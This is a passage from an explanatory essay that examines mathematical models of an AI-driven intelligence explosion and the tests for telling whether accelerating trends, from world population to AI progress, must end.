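The basic equation also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

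Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a given stock of computers can do on those tasks. Research needs all its tasks, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, total research cannot exceed

L/(1-α)^(1/(1-σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With Tadepalli's value for σ of 0.61, automating half the tasks could make research at most about six times as productive as people working alone. Automating 90 per cent raises the limit to about 370 times.

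Efficiency gains alone eventually run into this limit. Capability gains alone can't produce a blow-up either, because they spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. A blow-up needs returns above 1 for both kinds of progress. Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

When Tadepalli drew each input at random from its range of uncertainty, 49 per cent of the draws produced an explosion. The speed of efficiency progress mattered most. Explosions occurred in 85 per cent of the draws with the fastest fifth of speeds and in none with the slowest fifth. Existing estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 per cent mainly reflects how little anyone knows about it. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and for experiments, and either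 shortage could stop an explosion.

### Infinity as a definition

People who discuss these models use "intelligence explosion" for very different outcomes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up without more human labour or computing power from outside. Chan and colleagues call it an intelligence explosion if AI compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. This doesn't require capabilities to become infinite, and it could happen even with r below 1 if the first jump in speed were large enough.

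Eth and Davidson illustrate how much software could improve even in a fizzle. Suppose software is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research, and the returns are only 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. If the returns are above 1, they expect physical limits to slow progress eventually, but perhaps only after a tremendous amount of progress.

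*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate model that includes the rest of the economy. It adds two kinds of feedback: progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other research produces a singularity within six years.

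That result is not a forecast of infinite output. Davidson and Eth both co-authored the paper by Chan and colleagues, whose supplementary materials state that models of this kind "break down in the limit". According to the paper, real progress would stay finite because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and physical hardware can operate only so fast. Sandberg likewise holds that the equation stops applying before the blow-up date.

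Improving chips or making more of them could also keep progress accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent. It gives about 65 per cent for AI that improves chip technology and 80 per cent for AI that expands chip production. These figures are judgements, not statistical estimates. They concern whether progress would keep accelerating, not how soon anyone would notice. Acceleration from hardware could take longer to notice, because designing and making chips takes much longer than changing software.

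### Acceleration without a blow-up date

All these models use powers of A, and for a power law any super-exponential growth has a blow-up date. Ord looked at the more general case dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. At level A, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up all the gains from A₀ to infinity gives the time until the blow-up:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

As long as f stays positive, A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the integral is 1. For f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the integral is infinite.

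The function f(A) = A log A, essentially the form Kurzweil favoured, lies between the two and gives a double exponential, A₀^(e^t). It takes 2.3 units of time for A to grow from 10 to 10^10, another 2.3 to reach 10^100, and another 2.3 to reach 10^1000. Each tenfold increase in the exponent takes the same time, so A stays finite at every date and there is no blow-up.

Rising growth rates are therefore not enough to show that a blow-up is coming. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and remain finite at every date.

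### Generation time

The equations so far also assume that every improvement takes effect at once. In practice, an AI system has to design its successor, which must then be trained, tested and deployed before it can design the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

With f(A) = A² again and A starting at 1, the continuous equation has A reaching infinity after one generation. If A instead increases by A² in a single step each generation, a fixed generation time keeps it finite at any given date, but it still goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 10 trillion after six generations. With a generation time of six months, that takes three years.

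When growth happens in steps, Ord proves that A blows up if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, and A must grow without bound as the generations continue. Even very large gains per generation cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. A hundred generations take 5.2 years and a million take 14.4, but the total time grows without limit, so progress cannot blow up however much each generation improves on the last. If generation n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many generations take about 101 years in total, and A becomes infinite by then even if generation n adds only 1/n to it.

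This second case is mathematically sound but physically absurd. After about 91 years, the process has gone through 10^100 generations, and A has risen by only about 231. A single generation then lasts 10^-101 years, far less than the time light takes to cross an atomic nucleus. The equation would have stopped describing any real process long before that.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result with a different model. They took the equation used by Chan and colleagues and added a fixed delay before each improvement contributes to research. Any delay, however short, prevents a blow-up. Growth in A is still close to double exponential. With the average returns of 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually grows by 39 per cent over each interval equal to the delay.

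Li and colleagues also replaced smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random times. Without a delay, the model then gives a range of blow-up dates instead of a single date. If each idea improves software by 1 per cent, 90 per cent of the simulated dates fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months after the start. If each idea doubles software quality, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. They present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows how large a typical idea is.

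In Ord's examples, a generation could take decades if it involves developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months if it involves better training methods, and seconds if an AI system rewrites the software around itself. The shortest generations change only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves.

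Training is the most important delay in the software loop. According to Chan and colleagues, the main training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after training, or by using efficiency gains to train the next model faster. If each run took half as long as the last, even infinitely many runs would take a finite total time, and Ord's condition on generation times would hold. But Ord finds it very unlikely that training time could keep shrinking toward zero.

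### From a slow exponential to a plateau

Ord thinks a lower limit on generation time could produce growth in four phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at roughly today's pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, AI improves exponentially again, but much faster than in the first phase. Finally, it approaches a ceiling and growth levels off, as on an S-curve.

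To illustrate the middle phases, suppose that every generation doubles A, that the first takes six months, and that each is 10 per cent shorter than the one before. With no lower limit on the length of a generation, infinitely many would fit into 60 months. Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month.

| Month | Generations completed | Growth of A since the start | What is happening |
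|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | First generation begins |
| 50 | 17 | 131,000-fold | Generations reach the one-month limit |
| 60 | 27 | 134-million-fold | A doubles every month |

The two versions are identical for the first 50 months. A model that predicts a blow-up in month 60 would fit that whole period perfectly, but nothing special would happen in month 60. The predicted date would be only ten months later than the point when growth stopped accelerating, but the model would badly overestimate the level A would reach.

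The final ceiling might also be lower than people often assume. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. An explosion could stop at any of these limits, or earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. He doesn't find the absence of a singularity especially reassuring, because research at a steady ten times its present speed would still bring a decade of progress every year.

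### When the measure creates the infinity

So far A has stood for the quality or efficiency of software, but there is no agreed way to measure it, and the choice of scale can change how growth looks. Chess programs have improved at a fairly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players, which looks like linear growth. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times better odds of winning against a given opponent. Measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially.

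If a quantity blows up on a certain date, its logarithm blows up on the same date. Some other changes of scale remove the blow-up, just as a change of coordinates removed the apparent singularity at the edge of a black hole. Physicists call that a coordinate singularity because it came only from how they had measured space and time.

Ord gives an AI example based on the average time between failures, a common engineering measure. In the example, a system makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its tasks, and this error rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a month.

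| Month | Error rate | Average number of tasks between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0 | Infinite |

The right-hand column is 1,000/(10 - t), an exact hyperbola that blows up in month 10, even though the error rate only falls in a straight line to zero. Perfect reliability may be difficult, but it isn't impossible in the way that infinite knowledge is. The column could actually reach infinity, which would mean only that the system had stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

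The time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, can also become infinite. It is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If a system has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, its horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by that chance. The horizon is about 14 hours at a failure rate of 5 per cent an hour, 69 hours at 1 per cent, and infinite at zero.

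Ord doubts that an infinite METR horizon would mean infinite intelligence, or even human-level intelligence in every area. The tests cover routine professional work on a computer, and a system could be perfectly reliable at such work but still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily shorten the generation time, because it measures the length of the tasks a system can handle, not how quickly the system works.

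The horizon has nevertheless grown very fast. Chan and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024, while Tadepalli puts the doubling time at four to seven months. In 2023 the best systems could complete only research tasks that take a person seconds, and they can now do some that take experts hours or days. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the faster trend to projects of several months by mid-2028. That is far beyond what anyone has measured, because METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours and METR warns that its current tests can't be used to estimate longer horizons.

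### The AI 2027 curve

One well-known forecast gave the horizon a blow-up date deliberately. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. One version of the timeline model behind it assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes d months, all of them together take

d(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 10d

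months. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. In the power-law equation, this corresponds to r of about 1.15.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal argued that the forecasters had little evidence for this assumed curve, and that it led to an early date almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The arithmetic supports the second criticism. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, if the first doubling takes four months.

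| Starting horizon | Each doubling 10 per cent shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 22 months | 30 months |
| 1 minute | 30 months | 53 months |

Starting with a horizon 60 times shorter delays the result by almost two years on the exponential curve, but by less than nine months on the other curve. The second curve reaches infinity at 40 months whatever the starting horizon, so even starting at a microsecond could not delay the result beyond that.

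Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms in a reply but defended the general shape of the forecast. He argued that an AI system able to match people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so if such a system ever arrives, the horizon must become infinite at a finite date. This is a good answer to the objection that an infinite horizon is absurd, since it is no more absurd than zero errors. But it doesn't support the figure of 10 per cent, because the horizon could grow exponentially for years and become infinite only at the end.

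The forecasters' later AI Futures Model represents the automation of research in more detail. At its release in late 2025, it put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had, mainly because they expected smaller gains in research speed before that point. The new model still included an infinite horizon, but its forecast depended more on how much AI speeds up research.

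### How far automation has gone

Reports from AI companies show that this automation is under way. Anthropic's published figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, give little information about λ or β, but they show that AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. By mid-August, according to Li and colleagues, AI agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 working days for every human working day.

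Under Tadepalli's formula, if AI could do exactly 26 per cent of research tasks, even unlimited computing power would make research only about 2.2 times as productive as people working alone. At 75 per cent, the limit would be about 35 times. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figures are for the share of work completed, while the formula uses the share of tasks AI could do. But it suggests that people were still a serious bottleneck in August 2026, and that the limit on productivity could rise quickly if automation kept spreading at the same pace.

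Some of the remaining tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. They conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but newer systems are probably getting close.

None of these figures measures generation time, which determines whether Ord's theorem allows a singularity. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long they take to train each new model and to improve it afterwards with reinforcement learning. If a company automated all its coding but its training runs still took three months, its progress would be fast but could not blow up through that loop.

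## How to tell in advance that a trend cannot last

People who say that a trend can't last may mean that it must end some day, that it must end by a certain date, or that it is already ending. These claims need different evidence. Physical limits can show that growth must end some day, and calculating how quickly it uses up resources can sometimes give a date by which it must end. Forecasters need recent data to tell whether growth is slowing now, and those data are hard to interpret.

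### Physical ceilings

An economy that uses matter and energy cannot outgrow the space it can reach. Sandberg points out that because nothing travels faster than light, the volume within reach after t years is at most 4πc³t³/3, where c is the speed of light. After 150 years of expansion this volume grows by 2 per cent a year, and after 3,000 years by only 0.1 per cent. Exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth, so material growth cannot continue for ever at any constant percentage rate.

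The Bekenstein bound also limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. For a system with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre, the limit is about 10^43 bits. Suppose a one-kilogram storage device holds 10^14 bits today (about 12 terabytes) and its capacity doubles every two years. It would reach the bound in about 190 years.

Sandberg thinks the limits on information are very high, and he is less sure that knowledge, culture or pure value has any limit. If the universe contains only a finite number of useful facts, knowledge will follow an S-curve as the remaining facts get harder to find. Other things that people value could keep growing.

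Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, applied the same reasoning to ordinary economic growth. At 2 per cent a year, the world economy doubles every 35 years, and in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20.

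Some readers objected that people might keep improving their lives without using more matter. Karnofsky answers them in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He had already allowed in the original post that such an economy was imaginable, but he thought it would require a far greater transformation than all of human history so far, and he would not bet on it. That is a sensible judgement, but it isn't a physical limit like the speed of light.

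Other readers asked why they should care about a limit thousands of years away. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky replies that he tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would. To that observer, growth at today's rate has only just begun. This is a good reason to think we live in an unusual period, but it doesn't help forecast the next 30 years.

Distant ceilings matter much more when growth is fast. If the true ceiling is a million times higher than a forecaster thought, growth at 2 per cent a year can last about 700 years longer, but monthly doubling can last only 20 months longer.

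### Limits on power, chips and capital

Some limits are much closer, such as electrical power, cooling, memory, bandwidth, data and capital. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) look for measurable conditions on these resources that would rule out AI capability becoming infinite in finite time.

Available power limits computation through Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre cannot erase more than about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second, however good its chips are. If each unit of improvement takes at least a fixed number of erasures, capability can then grow no faster than linearly. This rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but growth could still be extremely fast, because today's chips use far more energy than the minimum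 and so have a lot of room to improve.

For capital, Jafari and colleagues use an equation very like the one for growing cities:

dK/dt = bK^ζ - δK - χ

The capital invested in AI, K, can become infinite only if returns are increasing (ζ above 1) and K starts above a threshold. Without deployment costs, the threshold is (δ/b)^(1/(ζ-1)), where δ is the rate at which equipment wears out or becomes obsolete and b is the rate of reinvestment. With ζ at 1.1, a 10 per cent rise in δ makes the threshold about 2.6 times as high. A company could therefore have increasing returns and still shrink because its chips go out of date too quickly.

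Jafari and colleagues also propose limits that people would choose, such as power caps and evaluations that a system must pass before development continues. These could keep growth within a safe range, but a cap doesn't show that the trend must end, because whoever imposes it can usually lift it.

### When a part outgrows the whole

A quantity that grows faster than the total it belongs to must eventually slow down. Suppose that an input makes up a fraction s of a total, and that the input grows at a rate g while the total grows at a lower rate G. After t years the input's share is se^((g-G)t), which reaches 100 per cent when

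t = ln(1/s)/(g - G)

If spending on a technology is 1 per cent of world output and grows at a continuous rate of 30 per cent a year while output grows at 3 per cent, it would absorb all output in about 17 years, or about 20 if those rates are year-on-year increases. In practice, spending would have to slow much earlier. If it can never exceed a tenth of output, it would reach that limit in about 8.5 years at the continuous rates.

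The result doesn't depend much on the starting share, since starting from 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent adds only 8.5 years. It depends more on the assumption that the total keeps growing at its old rate. Models of explosive growth predict that AI will speed up the growth of output, so keeping G at 3 per cent assumes that those models are wrong. The limit also applies only to spending. If each dollar buys more computing every year, the amount of computing can keep growing after spending levels off.

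### Price's forecast for science

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made an argument of this kind in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). According to Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price found that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. The foreword to a later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, says that science grew by about five orders of magnitude in three centuries, and stresses that Price expected this growth to follow a logistic curve and level off.

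Price concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away because, if science grew by another two orders of magnitude, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (quoted in Today in Science History).

At one doubling every 10 to 15 years, a hundredfold increase takes 66 to 100 years, which agrees with his deadline. But the population would also grow, and Price's remark implies that scientists already made up about 2 per cent of it. With population growth of 1.5 per cent a year, the share formula gives 72 to 125 years until everyone is a scientist.

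The number of scientists now grows more slowly than that. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, nearly 14 per cent more than four years earlier. At that rate the number doubles about every 22 years. UNESCO's definition differs from Price's, but the comparison suggests that he was right about the slowdown. However, growth slowed long before everyone was a researcher. Only about one person in 860 was a researcher in 2018, and if researchers and the population both kept growing at their 2014–2018 rates, reaching everyone would take more than 300 years.

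The number of scientific papers did not follow Price's forecast. The Conversation's *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year* (2024) describes an enormous expansion of research that he had considered unsustainable. Digital Scholarship's *The Price of Big Science* quotes Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, who found that publications still seemed to be growing exponentially. This is consistent with the share argument, which sets a limit on the number of scientists but not on the number of papers each one writes.

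### Steps that take a minimum time

If a quantity grows in steps, and each step takes at least τ years and multiplies it by at most m, the quantity cannot become infinite in a finite time. A minimum generation time rules out a blow-up in AI progress for the same reason.

These two limits show how long before its blow-up date a hyperbola must fail. On the basic curve with r = 2, the quantity grows m-fold while the time left falls from R to R/m. The next step therefore has R(1 - 1/m) years in which to happen, so the curve must fail once R is less than

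τm/(m - 1)

If AI improves only through training runs that take at least three months, and each run at most doubles its capability, a hyperbolic trend must fail at least six months before t*, the date when it would reach infinity. If each run can multiply capability by up to ten, the trend must fail at least 3.3 months before t*.

A forecaster in 1960 could have used limits on how fast a population can grow to challenge the population formula, because birth rates and the length of a human generation were already well known. Limits based on how long a technological step takes are less reliable, because engineers may find a way to shorten a step that seemed fixed, or to improve the technology without repeating that step.

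### Plotting the inverse

The simplest way to find out whether a hyperbolic trend is already ending is to plot 1/A instead of A. If A follows the basic hyperbola, 1/A falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. If A grows exponentially, 1/A falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero. If A follows an S-curve, 1/A levels off at 1/K, where K is the ceiling.

Yakovenko recommends this inverse plot for population. Physicists often use it to study phase transitions, but he knew of no demographic paper that used it. Researchers can draw it without choosing t*, whereas von Foerster and colleagues, and later Johansen and Sornette, had to choose t* first because they plotted the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time left until t*.

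Yakovenko's points stay close to a straight line until about 2000 and then rise above it. The table measures the slope separately for each decade, which reveals the change much sooner. It uses United Nations estimates of world population, N, in billions. The last column shows when 1/N would reach zero if it kept falling at that decade's rate.

| Decade | Fall in 1/N | Approximate blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
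| 1960–1970 | 0.061 | 2014 |
| 1970–1980 | 0.046 | 2029 |
| 1980–1990 | 0.037 | 2040 |
| 1990–2000 | 0.026 | 2063 |
| 2000–2010 | 0.020 | 2083 |
| 2010–2020 | 0.016 | 2101 |

On an exact hyperbola, the fall and the date would be the same for every decade, but here the fall gets smaller each time. In 1990 the population was still slightly ahead of von Foerster's formula, but someone who made this calculation could already have seen that growth was departing from the hyperbola.

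### Watching the date move

A forecaster can also estimate the feedback exponent from how fast the predicted blow-up date recedes. If a quantity follows dA/dt = kA^r, and the forecaster extends the latest slope of the plot of 1/A to zero, the predicted date moves later by 2 - r years every year. The date stays fixed when r = 2, recedes by one year per year with exponential growth (r = 1), and recedes by two years per year with linear growth (r = 0).

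In the table, the date moves 87 years later as the middle of the decade moves from 1965 to 2015, or about 1.7 years for each year that passes. This corresponds to an average r of about 0.3, so world population growth in this period was closer to linear than to exponential.

The predicted date can recede even when the equation has a singularity. With r = 1.5, it recedes by six months a year, although A becomes infinite at t*. In that case a forecaster should plot 1/√A, which falls in a straight line. Only a date that recedes by at least a year every year shows that growth is currently no faster than exponential.

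A predicted date can also stay nearly the same for reasons that have little to do with recent growth. Yakovenko had more than 60 years of extra data, yet his date of 2030 is close to the 2026 predicted by von Foerster and colleagues. Three centuries of earlier growth largely determine his date, and his formula has a separate term for the slowdown after 2000.

### Holding back recent data

Another test is to fit a curve without the most recent data and see whether it predicts them better than a simple alternative, such as an exponential that continues at the latest growth rate. The comparison is important because almost any rising curve will get the direction right.

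This test is weak when the blow-up date is far away. With 25 years left, a basic hyperbola grows by 25 per cent in the next five years, while an exponential that starts at the same rate grows by 22 per cent. Telling them apart would require data accurate to about 2 per cent. With ten years left, the hyperbola grows by 100 per cent in five years and the exponential by 65 per cent, so the difference is obvious, but there is much less time to act on it.

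A prediction can also fail because of a bad starting figure. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) noted that the speed of supercomputers had been growing by 82 per cent a year and expected the fastest to reach 10^18 operations a second by 2017. No machine in the Top500 ranking he used reached that speed until 2022. Most of the error came from his starting figure for 2015, 3.4 × 10^17, which was ten times the actual record, and not from a sharp slowdown. With the correct figure, the same growth rate gives a date of about 2021.

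### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, asked whether rapid progress in computing was about to speed up the whole economy. He pointed out that faster computing need not have this effect, because it cannot replace goods such as food, and most production also needs labour, energy and materials.

In his model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity between information and everything else is above 1, cheaper information takes a growing share of spending, and overall growth rises towards the growth rate of the information sector. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and further progress in computing matters less and less to the economy.

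*Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the amount of labour is constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The acceleration is slow at first because, with this elasticity, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows only a fifth as fast as effective capital. If effective capital grew by 10 per cent a year, capital's share of income would take about 145 years to rise from a third to 90 per cent, or less if investment also increased the stock of capital.

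If such a process were under way, several economic statistics should show it. *Are we approaching the singularity?* and Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* report Nordhaus's findings from U.S. data.

| Expected sign | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it was slowing |
| Prices of investment goods fall faster and faster relative to wages | No |
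| The capital stock rises rapidly relative to output | No |
| Capital's share of national income rises | Yes, but modestly |
| Information's share of the capital stock rises | Yes, but it was only 6 or 7 per cent |

Only two signs pointed towards a singularity, out of seven according to Futurism and six according to *Failed Singularity Model*. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which *Are we approaching the singularity?* takes to mean not before 2100.

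These tests are good evidence that computing had not transformed the American economy by the mid-2010s. They are weaker evidence about AI that improves AI, because rapid progress could begin inside a few companies long before it affected national statistics. Capital's share of income can also rise for reasons unrelated to computers. Nordhaus hoped the tests would provide a "running scoreboard", but results from 2015 are of little use for judging an economy with the AI systems of 2026.

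### Fitting an S-curve too early

When growth is slowing, forecasters usually want to know next where it will stop, but the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about this. Suppose that two quantities start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. By the time an exponential would have reached 10, the first quantity is at 9.2 and the second at 9.9, a difference that a measurement error of 10 per cent could hide. By the time the exponential would have reached 100, the quantities are at 50 and 91, and the difference is easy to detect.

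Fitting a curve to real data is harder because the forecaster must also estimate the initial growth rate. A curve that starts slightly faster and has a lower ceiling can look almost the same as one that starts slower and has a higher ceiling.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) ran about 35,000 fits to artificial data. They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20 per cent in nine cases out of ten. If the data end before the midpoint, the error can be much larger. The 20 per cent figure applies only if the quantity follows a single S-curve. As Modis's forecast for American oil showed, even a very close fit cannot rule out a new technology that starts another curve.

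### Why a measured exponent cannot settle the matter

A forecaster might measure the strength of the feedback directly rather than fit a whole curve. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating how much faster a system improves as it becomes more capable. If a 1 per cent rise in capability goes with more than a 1 per cent rise in the speed of improvement, they treat this as a warning of runaway growth. If the rise in speed stays at or below 1 per cent and resources are limited, they consider a blow-up impossible.

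*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows why measurements over a limited range cannot prove or rule out a blow-up, in which A reaches infinity in a finite time. The total time depends on how fast A grows at every level from the present one to infinity, and growth beyond the measured range determines whether that total is finite.

Suppose a quantity A grows from 1 to 1,000 according to dA/dt = A², with t in years. The exponent is 2 over this whole range, and the fitted curve reaches infinity one year after the start. But if the law changes at 1,000 to dA/dt = 1,000A, growth becomes exponential and A is finite at every date.

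Now suppose that dA/dt = √A as A rises from 1 to 1,000. The growth rate falls from 100 to about 3 per cent a year over 61 years, and most forecasters would then expect the slowdown to continue. If the exponent on A then changes from ½ to 2, with no sudden jump in the growth rate, A becomes infinite about 32 years later.

Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also suggests looking at whether the exponent is rising or falling, and at how much shorter the generation time could become. When the exponent is close to 1, he expects measurements of intelligence to be too rough to show whether it is above or below.

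Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring capability by how far a system's errors have fallen towards the lowest possible level. On this scale, a system whose errors are on average three times that minimum can improve by at most ln 3, or about 1.1 units. Its capability can never become infinite, so their criterion for infinite growth doesn't fit the scale they recommend.

### How much warning could there be?

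Li and colleagues modelled improvements to AI software as separate ideas that arrive at random times, and calculated how soon an ideal observer could detect an explosion. The observer sees every idea and knows the initial rate. The observer also knows that either ideas keep arriving at a constant average rate, which gives exponential growth, or each idea makes the next one arrive sooner by a known factor. The observer must decide which is happening, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error in either case.

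Let ℓ be the natural logarithm of the factor by which each idea speeds up the arrival of the next. When ℓ is small, the observer needs about

3.2/ℓ^(2/3)

ideas. The evidence builds up with the cube of the number of ideas, because each new gap between ideas differs more from what steady growth would predict. The table gives exact results for the average returns that Chan and colleagues use, starting when software doubles roughly every 4.5 months. Both ranges cover the middle 90 per cent of cases.

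| Improvement from each idea | Months until blow-up | Ideas needed | Average month of decision | Time left after decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 4.4–6.9 months |
| 100% | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 0.9–2.8 months |
| 900% | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 2–19 days |

An observer can recognise the explosion with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small ideas, but only very late if it consists of a few large ones. If each idea doubles the quality of software, for example, progress is already about ten times as fast as at the start by the time the observer can be confident that an explosion is under way.

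A real observer would do worse. Li and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that someone who doesn't know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough. What counts as one idea is also unclear. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. An observer could reasonably count the manuscripts, the families, or only the few results that changed how people did research.

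The forecast's uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. In the model where each idea doubles software quality, the standard deviation of the time left is always about 37 per cent of its average. That is about nine months when the average is two years, and about three weeks when it is two months. The expected date also moves later while the observer waits for an idea and jumps earlier when one arrives, so a few months of the date moving later is not good evidence that the explosion has stopped.

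Suppose a government needs 12 months to put a safety measure in place and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the blow-up. Li and colleagues calculate that it must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their example the doubling time begins at 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late.

All these figures assume that the feedback exponent is known. When Li and colleagues instead used a wide range of possible returns, based on one published estimate, the chance of an explosion was 74 per cent. If an explosion happened, the median wait was about 17 months, but there was a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait was infinite, because exponents just above 1 give dates so distant that they outweigh all the early ones.

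The model also casts doubt on one possible early sign that Johansen and Sornette looked for, waves in the data that get shorter as a singularity approaches. Separate ideas produce such waves in this model, but their size is only about three parts in a quadrillion when each idea doubles software quality. They reach 11 per cent only if each idea makes the next arrive ten times as fast.

### A checklist

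| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ceiling | Growth must end eventually | Whether it will end within the next few decades |
| Share of a total | The latest date for an input to slow down, if the total keeps growing at its old rate | When the slowdown will begin, or how much each unit of input will produce |
| Minimum time per step | How long before t* a hyperbola must fail | Whether someone will find a faster step |
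| Inverse plot | Whether growth still follows a basic hyperbola | Whether a curve with another exponent has a blow-up date |
| Refitting over time | That recent growth is no faster than exponential, if the date from the inverse plot recedes by a year or more every year | Whether acceleration will return |
| Holding back data | Which of two curves predicted recent growth better | Much about the choice of curve while t* is far away |
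| Nordhaus's tests | Whether computing is speeding up the whole economy | Whether acceleration has begun in a few companies |
| S-curve fit | The approximate ceiling, once growth has passed the midpoint | A reliable ceiling before then, or whether another S-curve will follow |
| Measured feedback exponent | How strong the feedback has been so far | Whether the quantity will eventually blow up |
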